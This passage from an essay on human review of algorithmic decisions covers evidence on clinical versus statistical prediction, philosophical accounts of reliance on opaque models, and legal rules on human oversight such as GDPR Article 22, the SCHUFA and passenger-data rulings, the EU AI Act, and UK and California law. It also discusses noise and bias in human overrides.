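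Philosophers also dispute whether an argument about political authority works for belief. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that an authority's word preempts other reasons, but denies that Raz's account of legitimacy can explain why it is rational to believe the authority. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower thesis that permits rational disagreement in a limited range of cases. For an agency, the practical issue is whether its officers can recognise those cases. Psychologists have collected evidence on this since the 1950s.

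### Clinicians and formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from a person's test scores and records. A clinician can weigh them up in her head, or a formula can combine them mechanically. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that used both methods to predict outcomes such as success in training and reoffending. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

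Meehl also gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 0.9 probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the equation. The example is persuasive because anyone can confirm the fracture and everyone knows it will probably keep him at home. But other people can't readily check a clinician's sense that a patient is more motivated than his scores suggest, and they don't know how much that motivation would change the outcome.

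By the time Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were nearly 100 comparisons, with much the same results. One study they describe, by Leli and Filskov, comes close to testing human review. A rule for detecting progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests classified 83% of new cases correctly. With the same data, experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly and inexperienced ones 63%. When they could also see the rule's conclusions, the experienced clinicians improved to 75% and the inexperienced ones to 68%, but both groups would have done better by accepting all of the rule's conclusions.

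Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians identify too many exceptions to a formula, so more of their changes to its conclusions are wrong than right (*r* < 1/2 in the notation above). They thought clinicians who overrode the formula less often might beat it, but that this had not been adequately studied. More recent studies of overrides provide relevant evidence.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies in which human judges and a mechanical procedure predicted the same outcomes in health or behaviour. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, which usually favour the mechanical procedure because it costs less. Experience didn't change the pattern,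 and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data. This counts against the argument that a conversation supplies what a score leaves out, although a general impression from an interview is very different from a specific fact, such as that a prescription was for the patient's pet.

Later reviews mostly agree. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, found statistical methods 13% more accurate than clinicians in their most stringent set of mental-health studies. In a 2013 meta-analysis of hiring and admissions, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that predictions correlated with later job performance at 0.44 when a formula combined applicants' information and 0.28 when people did. Formulas do better partly because they are consistent, which many people also see as a form of impartiality.

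These studies mostly compare ways of combining information already collected, so they are much weaker evidence about an officer who goes and gets a payroll record. In 1996, Grove and Meehl attributed the few cases where clinicians beat the formula partly to chance and partly to the clinicians having more information. An officer with new payslips would have the same advantage, but she could also enter the payslips into the formula. Overall, this research supports having people gather facts and use a formula to weigh them, except when they find something like a broken leg.

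### Following guidance without understanding it

Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that people routinely follow formulas they don't understand, and are often right to. This counters the possible objection that doing so is irresponsible. He calls it mere conformity when someone knows what the guidance tells them to do but not what justifies it, and knowing conformity when they know both. A child can avoid burns because she understands that the stove is hot, or because her parents told her not to touch it. Obeying her parents works only because their advice responds to the danger, but she doesn't need to know that.

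Ferreira sees this as a division of deliberative labour. A bank manager may approve loans on the advice of a system that compares applicants with past borrowers, even if nobody can explain its classifications. If the system is right often enough, lending continues and both sides benefit. Courts do something similar when they adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning, sometimes because they lack the expertise to do so. If people had to understand all the guidance they follow, they would be limited to what they can work out by themselves.

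Ferreira distinguishes this defence of acting on guidance from reliabilism about belief. Even if the manager's belief about an applicant were justified on reliabilist grounds, she wouldn't know when the system was likely to fail, how to repair it or whom to hold accountable. She would also be bad at extending its advice to new cases. If she noticed that good customer reviews helped applicants, she might give reviews far too much weight, because she couldn't see the dozens of other factors. Ferreira makes an exception for practices that require participants to have real understanding, such as education and perhaps legal judgment.

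He also assumes that the process works, and thinks we can only judge an inscrutable process by its outcomes. But outcomes can be hard to observe. A bank that refuses someone a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it. Ferreira also sees no systematic difference between following a malformed process and having no process, because people fail to reach their goal either way. Robodebt suggests that there can be one. If an agency can't establish someone's earnings, it may lose some money by doing nothing, but if it follows a bad method, it demands money from people who owe none.

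### From past success to the next case

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone, which he calls "brute induction", can't justify relying on a deep learning model. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, partly because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away. A particular model's test results are better evidence, but training can produce many models that score equally well on a test and behave differently in use. There may also be so many kinds of unusual case that even a large test set misses many of them. Because the models are opaque, scientists can't inspect them to tell which will perform well in use. Duede concludes that trust in the models needs some other basis, not that they are unreliable. He thinks this basis must be philosophically new, since it can't be the same as our reasons for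 trusting instruments or human experts.

This is a good argument against relying on a vendor's test results, but it is less convincing against the model's record where an institution uses it. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains what statistics can guarantee. If nobody has used the test cases to choose the model, and they are a random sample of the cases it will be used on, its success rate on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an estimate from *N* cases is off by at least *d* is no more than 2e^(−2*Nd*²). With 1,000 files, the chance of being off by five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. Unusual cases don't undermine this estimate, because they will turn up in a random sample about as often as they do in the agency's work. They matter more for the severity of errors, since 1,000 files could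 easily omit the one in 10,000 that leads to a wrongful prosecution.

The guarantee doesn't apply to accuracy on the training data. A deep network can fit pure noise and then fail on new data. The guarantee also doesn't hold when the cases change. Some symptoms that first helped predict COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. Using a model can itself change what it predicts, as when a forecast of infections leads a government to impose a lockdown. Models can also rely on shortcuts. One model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People can also deliberately manipulate the inputs. A benefits agency might find that new kinds of employment contract make irregular wages more common among honest claimants, or that fraudsters have learned what triggers a flag.

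Grote and colleagues also question the social indicators in computational reliabilism. A history of successful use and the trust of experts are good evidence where people agree on how to use a model. In courts and hospitals, people may still disagree about how much weight its output deserves, so the theory risks assuming the answer it is supposed to provide. Grote and colleagues also object that Duede leaves open what the new basis for trust would be. An agency doesn't have to wait for one, because its staff could detect many changes in the model's accuracy by regularly investigating a random sample of files, without reviewing every flag.

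### One claimant, several rates

Even an accurate, up-to-date success rate may not settle how well supported a claim about one person is. Suppose the agency's model is right about 940 of 1,000 flags. Of the 1,000, 900 concern people with steady salaries, and 880 of those are right. The other 100 concern seasonal workers, and only 60 of those are right. If the claimant is a seasonal fruit picker, 60% is a better guide than 94%. But he may also have two employers and a common surname, and the agency may have no record of how often the model is right about people like that.

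Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Stefan Buijsman that a system need only be reliable across a local range of similar cases, as long as the range is wide enough to show that the link between input and output is not accidental. Under this proposal, the agency could not use the 94% figure for the fruit picker. The agency would still have to decide which similarities count, and an officer who knows about seasonal work may be the best person to judge that.

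Some philosophers think that even the right rate can't justify a claim about an individual. L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Any given spectator probably didn't pay, but it seems wrong to hold him liable on that basis. It still seems wrong if only ten people had paid. A simple reliabilist has trouble explaining this, because accusing spectators at random would then be right 99% of the time. One explanation is that the evidence has to be connected to what the individual did. A fraud flag that depends on a mismatch in a person's own wage records has some connection to their conduct, while one that depends mainly on their postcode and family size is closer to the rodeo case. An officer could make the connection by comparing the person's payslips with what they declared, but a computer with access to both could do the same.

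## Review as a procedural safeguard, and what the law requires

Even if a computer could compare payslips with declarations as well as any officer, many people would still want an officer involved. They think the agency owes the claimant a person who will hear his side, give him reasons and take responsibility for the result, much as a court owes a trial even to a guilty man. Lawmakers have largely adopted this view, but some of their rules are hard to explain unless review also makes the agency's conclusions more likely to be true.

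### Nine jobs for the human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the person in the loop to do. They list nine possible roles, and only some of them concern accuracy. In a corrective role, a reviewer fixes factual errors, counteracts bias, or adapts an output to circumstances the model ignores. For example, a system that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion, so a doctor has to adjust the estimate for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. In other roles, the reviewer gives reasons, protects the dignity of the people affected, or takes responsibility. She might also take over in an emergency, slow the process down, help people use the system, preserve a human job, or show that somebody has done something about automation. A regulator could want some of these things even if they reduced accuracy.

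Michigan's unemployment agency gives some idea of how much human review can reduce errors. Its fraud-detection system, MIDAS, flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the findings that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap. Even if it does, a 44% error rate is too high to justify taking someone's wages. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination, which could make the findings more accurate but still not accurate enough.

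Crootof and colleagues call giving reasons a "justificatory" role, meaning that reasons help to make a decision legitimate to the people it affects. This is different from making a claim reasonable to accept as true. A prisoner denied parole needs to know why so that he can decide whether to contest the decision. But Crootof and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, so adding a human could make a decision *seem* legitimate even if her explanation is inaccurate. An officer who can't tell why the model flagged a claimant may come up with a plausible reason of her own, and the claimant may then waste his appeal answering it.

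The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, an institution that lets a machine make an important decision about someone treats him as an object, because it reduces him to his data, while a human decision-maker respects him simply by being human. In the weak form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, a human decision-maker respects him through what she does, such as considering his circumstances or letting him challenge the agency's account of him. The strong form oddly implies that a clerk who confirms 400 decisions a day without reviewing them has respected 400 people.

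It is fair to hold a reviewer accountable if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without them, she cannot help the claimant, and she may be what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it.

### A moral wrapper

One can fully accept a reliabilist account of belief and still hold that review is morally necessary. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) takes roughly this position. It compares a well-trained neural network to an expert birdwatcher who reliably recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher but can't say exactly how she does it. Demands for an explanation of how the network reaches its outputs may therefore be misplaced if their purpose is to justify believing those outputs.

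Some uses of a model also need a moral justification, which Smart and colleagues argue reliability can't provide. They say the institution has to surround the model's outputs with robust human processes, which they call a moral "wrapper". On this account, the officer's review makes it permissible to act on the fraud flag, but the agency may have been justified in believing the flag before she saw it.

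In practice, the wrapper is likely to do both jobs. Smart and colleagues point out that a model can't take account of extenuating circumstances, or of relevant information nobody anticipated, unless someone retrains it. An officer who listens to claimants will hear about both. If a claimant hid his job because he needed the money for his daughter's treatment, the agency might treat him more leniently, but its belief that he hid the job is still true. If he declared the job in a letter, that belief is false.

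### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looks for a justification for a right to human review and doesn't find one. He considers only decisions that governments make in large numbers and have enough past data to predict well, such as those about welfare, bail and hiring. This leaves out many of the matters that courts now settle by trial.

Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none supports one. Human decisions might be more accurate across the population. The individual might have an interest in taking part and in giving or receiving reasons. Machine decisions might be defective in themselves, because nobody has reasoned about the particular person, or they might have bad effects on others. On the first ground, human decisions aren't always better. In 2018, under pressure from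 residents, Flint gave up a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

Huq also thinks the contrast between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks. People design the system and shape the data it learns from, so a demand for a human decision is a demand about when people are involved. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people it rates as 70% likely to default do default. Huq's right is broader, since he thinks it would usually be the best response to worries about due process, privacy and discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his aim as better machines, though he concedes that machines may not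 suit every decision.

Letting individuals appeal to a human can also increase the total number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical case in which mainly wealthy parents appeal their children's low grades, most of which are correct. Suppose a system grades 1,000 students and gets 100 grades wrong. Sixty families appeal, ten of them with good reason. The reviewer corrects eight of those ten grades but also raises 15 of the 50 that were right. The eight students are better off, but there are now 107 wrong grades, so the grades as a whole are slightly less trustworthy.

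One reply, from Solove and Matsumi (2024), is that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle and may never be able to. They add that relying on what can be counted may change the decision itself. An agency that wants to know whether someone would be a good foster parent might end up asking how often she has moved house. But they also say that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output, so their argument supports letting a person make the decision more than it supports having a person check an algorithm's decision.

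*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) starts from the fact that most rules have exceptions. It judges whether a data-driven rule respects people who may be exceptions by how individualised the rule is, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm it could do. A fraud flag for a seasonal fruit picker would do badly on all three if the model didn't account for seasonal work and the agency might prosecute. This is a good reason to treat the picker more carefully, but a better computer system could perhaps do that, so it doesn't clearly count against Huq.

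The strongest reply to Huq may come from an anecdote he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. A right to a well-calibrated system would not help Taylor if the system were right about almost everyone else. The dispute is over whether she has a claim to have somebody examine her own case or only to be judged by a good system. If she has a claim to the examination, the extra wrong grades in the school example might be acceptable, just as courts let some guilty people go free to give everyone a fair trial.

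### When a decision is "solely" automated

The best-known legal rule on human review is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. These requirements apply however accurate the automated system is.

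It might hope to escape them by having an employee approve every result. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018 try to prevent this. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. She should also consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the system's results without any real influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. (Whether reviewers who do have real influence perform as the law assumes is another matter, and Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is sceptical.)

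The guidelines require that the reviewer be able to change the outcome, but not that her changes improve it. An officer who read every file, rejected one flag in ten and was usually wrong to do so would still seem to meet the test, as long as she counted as competent.

Meaningful review takes a decision outside Article 22, so the person affected loses the article's right to express a view and contest the result. This loss matters unless the review itself gave him a hearing, and it may not have, since an officer can read all the relevant data and change the decision without ever speaking to him. He may then get a better-supported decision but have fewer chances to argue with it.

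In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had to determine who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score that led a lender to refuse her a loan. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, but the company would explain its methods only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

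The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score under the rules for automated decisions and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at it. In a 2025 case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, the same court added that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used.

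SCHUFA makes it harder to pass off an automated conclusion as a human one by having somebody sign it. But whether a lender draws strongly on a score depends on how much it relies on the score, not on whether relying on something else would be wiser. A lender that ignored a highly accurate score and relied on its staff's hunches could avoid the ruling and make worse predictions. This suggests that the judges were mainly protecting the applicant's ability to understand and challenge the decision about her.

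American courts have also limited how much an algorithm may decide. In a 2016 case that Huq discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The court relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, so this ruling is also easier to read as protecting the offender than as a view about what makes a prediction well supported.

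### Screening air passengers

The clearest legal support for treating review as an epistemic condition comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), better known as *Ligue des droits humains*. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the law that put an EU directive on terrorism and serious crime into effect in Belgium. Under the directive, airlines send passengers' booking records to a passenger information unit in each country, which uses computers to compare the records with databases and preset criteria and find people the authorities should examine further. Someone at the unit must review each "hit" individually before passing it to the police or another authority.

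The judges upheld the directive but read it narrowly. They noted that the automated checks used unverified data and that, in 2018 and 2019, human review found at least five out of six people flagged were false positives. A police force that acted on hits without review would therefore have been wrong at least that often.

This figure depends on the reviewers' conclusions being correct. If the reviewers cleared some people who deserved further examination, the computers were more accurate than the figure suggests. It also leaves out dangerous passengers whom the computers never flagged, since nobody at the unit would have reviewed them as hits.

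In EU law, a measure that interferes with fundamental rights must be appropriate, meaning capable of helping to achieve its aim. The judges said that the false positives and possible false negatives limited the system's appropriateness but didn't destroy it, since the system had already helped to identify passengers who posed a risk. In paragraph 124, they added that its appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the later non-automated verification. This is very close to the removal test. If the review were removed and the computers stayed the same, the authorities would have much weaker grounds for treating a passenger as a suspect. The judges were assessing a whole system rather than the justification of particular beliefs, but on their account the system works because somebody checks each hit.

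They also set out what the check must involve. The unit may pass on a hit only if the review finds something that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion. Its staff need clear, objective criteria so that they treat similar cases alike, and they must keep records of their reviews. Where applicable, the authorities must prefer the result of the individual review to the computer's.

Because at least five in six hits are false positives, a reviewer who rejected every hit unread would usually be right, but the system would never find anyone. Requiring reviewers to look for reasonable suspicion makes more sense than simply requiring correct answers, because it obliges them to keep the hits that give grounds for suspicion.

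Other duties protect passengers in ways largely unrelated to whether the hit is correct. Reviewers must look for discriminatory results and withhold a hit if they have reason to believe that the processing leads to discrimination, so they might have to discard a correct one. The authorities must make sure that the passenger can understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, though they needn't reveal the criteria at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

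The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out self-learning AI systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. It based this on the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined" (paragraph 194). The ruling's wording doesn't seem to exclude a model that engineers train once, test and then leave unchanged.

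Paragraph 195 gives the broader reason that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a hit. That could make the individual review redundant and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. A model that never changes after training can be just as opaque, so this reasoning might apply to it even if paragraph 194 doesn't.

The reasoning is more convincing for some kinds of review than for others. A reviewer who finds that a hit belongs to another passenger with the same name can reject it without understanding the program. But if she couldn't find out what had counted against a passenger, she would find it very hard to tell whether the program had picked him out because of his ethnic origin. The passenger would have the same difficulty in court. Opacity therefore hinders review as a safeguard more than it hinders simple checks of fact.

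The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* argues that these conditions were not enough, because the judges curtailed almost every central part of the directive but still upheld an instrument of indiscriminate surveillance. Review can reduce the number of innocent people who attract further attention, but the authorities still collect and screen everyone's records.

### Two people for one face

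The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the design of human oversight more directly. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in credit scoring, public benefits and remote biometric identification. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must build the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

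These requirements do not oblige anyone to review every output. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, as when police compare a face in CCTV footage with a watchlist. Nobody may act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport.

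The Act's two-person requirement makes far more sense as protection against mistaking one face for another than as just a way to treat the suspect with respect, since one attentive officer could give him reasons and answer for the arrest. But a second check protects against mistakes only if the second person doesn't just repeat the first person's verdict. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, set fairly loose conditions for the two checks. The two people can work for the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically.

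The two-person rule has a large exception. It doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a mistaken identification can do the most harm, and the exception doesn't require evidence that the technology is more accurate there. Police who identify someone from recorded footage still couldn't make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. But this restriction resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, and one officer's check might satisfy it.

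These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to remote biometric identification and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery.

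### Meaningful by what measure?

European guidelines mostly define meaningful review by the reviewer's position and actions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, instead defines oversight as meaningful when it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Oversight is effective if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer or more reliable. The document also recommends practical measures, but it expressly offers no legal interpretation.

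If people rely heavily on a system's recommendations and accept them mainly because a machine produced them, the EDPS would treat the process as automated by default. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say, but they frequently followed the rating. Under the EDPS's approach, it matters why officers followed the rating, as well as whether they had the authority to disagree.

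Under the EDPS definition, the officer who reads every file but makes the decisions worse isn't providing meaningful oversight, even though she might satisfy the European guidelines. The definition is therefore close to an epistemic condition, but "quality" also includes fairness, so a reviewer could meet the definition without making any conclusion better supported. The definition is hard to apply to a single case. A claimant can ask whether the officer opened his file and had the power to clear him, but he can't easily find out whether officers improve decisions on average, and the agency may not know either.

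Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The government can issue regulations that further define meaningful involvement, but the Act doesn't require reviewers to improve the result.

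The Act also changed the default. Since the relevant provisions came into force in February 2026, organisations in Britain have generally been free to make significant decisions without human involvement, though stricter conditions apply if they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about any significant automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Human review is therefore now mostly something people can request after the decision. It may still uncover a mistake, but only for people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to complain.

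California's privacy regulator adopted a more detailed definition of human involvement in 2025. Its rules on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about things such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decision-making.

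Consumers can generally opt out of such decisions, but a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Some hiring and admissions tools are also exempt from the opt-out requirement if they work for the business's purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. In those cases, evidence about the tool takes the place of the opt-out. Huq would probably welcome this, although a tool could work well enough for an employer and still be wrong about many applicants.

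### Support, protection or both

The instruments differ partly because they regulate different things. Some determine when a person gets certain rights, while others specify what an authority must do before it acts on a result. The classification in the last column is an interpretation of their effects, since none of them uses these categories.

| Instrument | What it requires of review | Main role of review |
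|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and the 2018 guidelines | A reviewer with authority and competence who considers the relevant data, or a right to human intervention | Protection of the person, with some support for the finding |
| SCHUFA ruling (2023) | No review of its own, but a lender's formal decision doesn't displace a score on which it draws strongly | Protection |
| Court of Justice of the European Union on passenger data (2022) | Individual review of every hit before the unit passes it on | Both |
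| AI Act, Article 14, general duties | Overseers who can understand, disregard and stop the system | Both |
| AI Act, Article 14, biometric rule | Separate verification by two people before any action, with exceptions | Mainly support |
| EDPS definition (2025, not binding) | Involvement that improves the quality of decisions | Both |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, or human intervention on request | Protection, with some support |
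| California's rules | Informed analysis and authority to change the result, or in some cases an appeal | Protection, with some support |

One way to test this classification is to imagine an audit that finds an institution's reviewers confirm wrong results as readily as correct ones. This would almost defeat the case for passenger screening, because the judges tied the system's appropriateness to verification that works. Having two people confirm a face would no longer serve its purpose, even if they followed the rule exactly. By the EDPS definition, the oversight wouldn't be meaningful unless it improved decisions in some other way. But a British claimant would still have the right to put his case to a human being, and the audit would be a reason to give him a better reviewer.

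If the reviewers were good but the model became almost perfect, the main reason for checking every passenger hit would be much weaker, because there would be far fewer false positives. The directive would still prohibit the authorities from taking a decision that significantly affected a passenger based only on the model's output. Article 22 would also still apply, since neither rule depends on how accurate the model is.

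## Does human intervention make an impartial computation subjective?

A claimant whose file goes to a tired or hostile officer may not feel protected by the review. The model always gives the same flag for the same records, but his result now depends on which officer is on duty. He could reasonably complain that the agency spoiled an impartial procedure by adding a person. This objection combines three complaints: reviewers disagree with one another and with themselves, their overrides can favour some groups, and they can hide their reasons, whereas an agency can publish a fixed rule.

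### Noise and hidden reasons

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of the complaint about disagreement in *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. In one exercise, underwriters at an insurance company priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. For example, one might quote $9,500 and another $16,700.

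Some noise arises because some people are generally harsher than others. Equally harsh people can also react differently to particular cases. For example, one officer may distrust the self-employed while another distrusts people who often move house. The same person may also judge the same case differently from one day to the next. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satirical essay that treats human judgement as a risky new technology, mentions that when pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, their two sets of assessments had a correlation of only 0.63, where perfect consistency would be 1.

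The essay also calls human minds black boxes. It describes a patient, P.S., whose surgeons had severed the connection between the two halves of his brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to the half that controls speech and a snowy scene to the other half. P.S. pointed to a picture of a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. The speaking half had never seen the snow, so he explained that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. An officer with an intact brain might similarly be swayed by her dislike of a claimant's manner and sincerely blame a gap in his records.

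A simple formula can be much more open. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the entire score sheet that Kentucky used from March 2011 to predict whether defendants would misbehave before trial. It has twelve questions, each with a fixed number of points, so a defendant who thinks his score is wrong can find which answer is responsible. But this advantage depends on somebody publishing the formula, and the makers of the NarxCare opioid score haven't published its full list of inputs.

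### Who benefits from discretion

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) also uses Kentucky to study whether judges' discretion favours some groups. Judges there already knew whether the score sheet rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who could then go home without paying. The law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, so Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants with and without the new recommendation.

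Across 142,089 cases, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, and it would have come from Black defendants' higher average risk scores.

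Most of the racial difference came from judges in areas with more Black defendants following the recommendation less. Judges favouring the white defendants in their own courtrooms probably isn't the main explanation, because the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant when Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges political cover if a released defendant committed a crime, and that judges in more racially mixed areas expected less cover. The evidence for this is indirect, and the link with the racial mix of defendants was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that included whether the county was rural. Whatever the reason, Black defendants benefited less from a recommendation that was identical for everyone with the same score.

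In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a Virginia scheme that scored people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. They compared defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Among high scorers, judges were about three percentage points less likely to keep Black defendants out of custody than white ones, a substantial difference given that judges kept only 16% of high scorers out of custody. The racial difference among low scorers was not significant.

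Judges favoured young people even more. Defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to avoid custody than older defendants with the same score. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the judges were largely discounting a factor that belonged in the score. Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score to test whether judges who departed from the official one were picking up risks it had missed, and found no evidence of this.

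However, courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) described the judges' deviations as suggesting "alternative objectives". A judge can accept that a 20-year-old will probably reoffend, still think prison would be wrong for him, and override the recommendation without disputing the prediction. The racial difference is much harder to defend this way, though judges may have been responding to details of the cases that the researchers' data didn't include.

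The scheme didn't detectably change racial disparities across Virginia, partly because judges were already sentencing Black and white defendants unequally. But disparities grew in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, suggests that bias against outsiders may explain why race predicts judges' departures from the algorithm's advice.

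Reviewers sometimes favour people out of self-interest. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee. About 60% of the managers used an algorithm's recommendation when it was a high rating, but only about 42% did when it was a low one. Their reluctance to use low ratings was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, a personal stake the algorithm didn't have, and not with a belief that the algorithm was faulty.

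Human involvement can also reduce disparities. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, examined which reports of possible harm to children led to an investigation. It found smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status when people used the algorithm than in a simulation where the algorithm decided alone. The simulation had more investigations of disadvantaged groups, but these additional investigations weren't associated with a greater reduction in harm to those groups.

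In recruitment, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) similarly found that recruiters' oversight raised a measure of gender fairness from at most 0.699 for the algorithm's recommendations to 0.791. Recruiters searching by hand scored slightly higher, at 0.813. So whether discretion makes results less equal seems to depend on who exercises it and what the model would have done without them.

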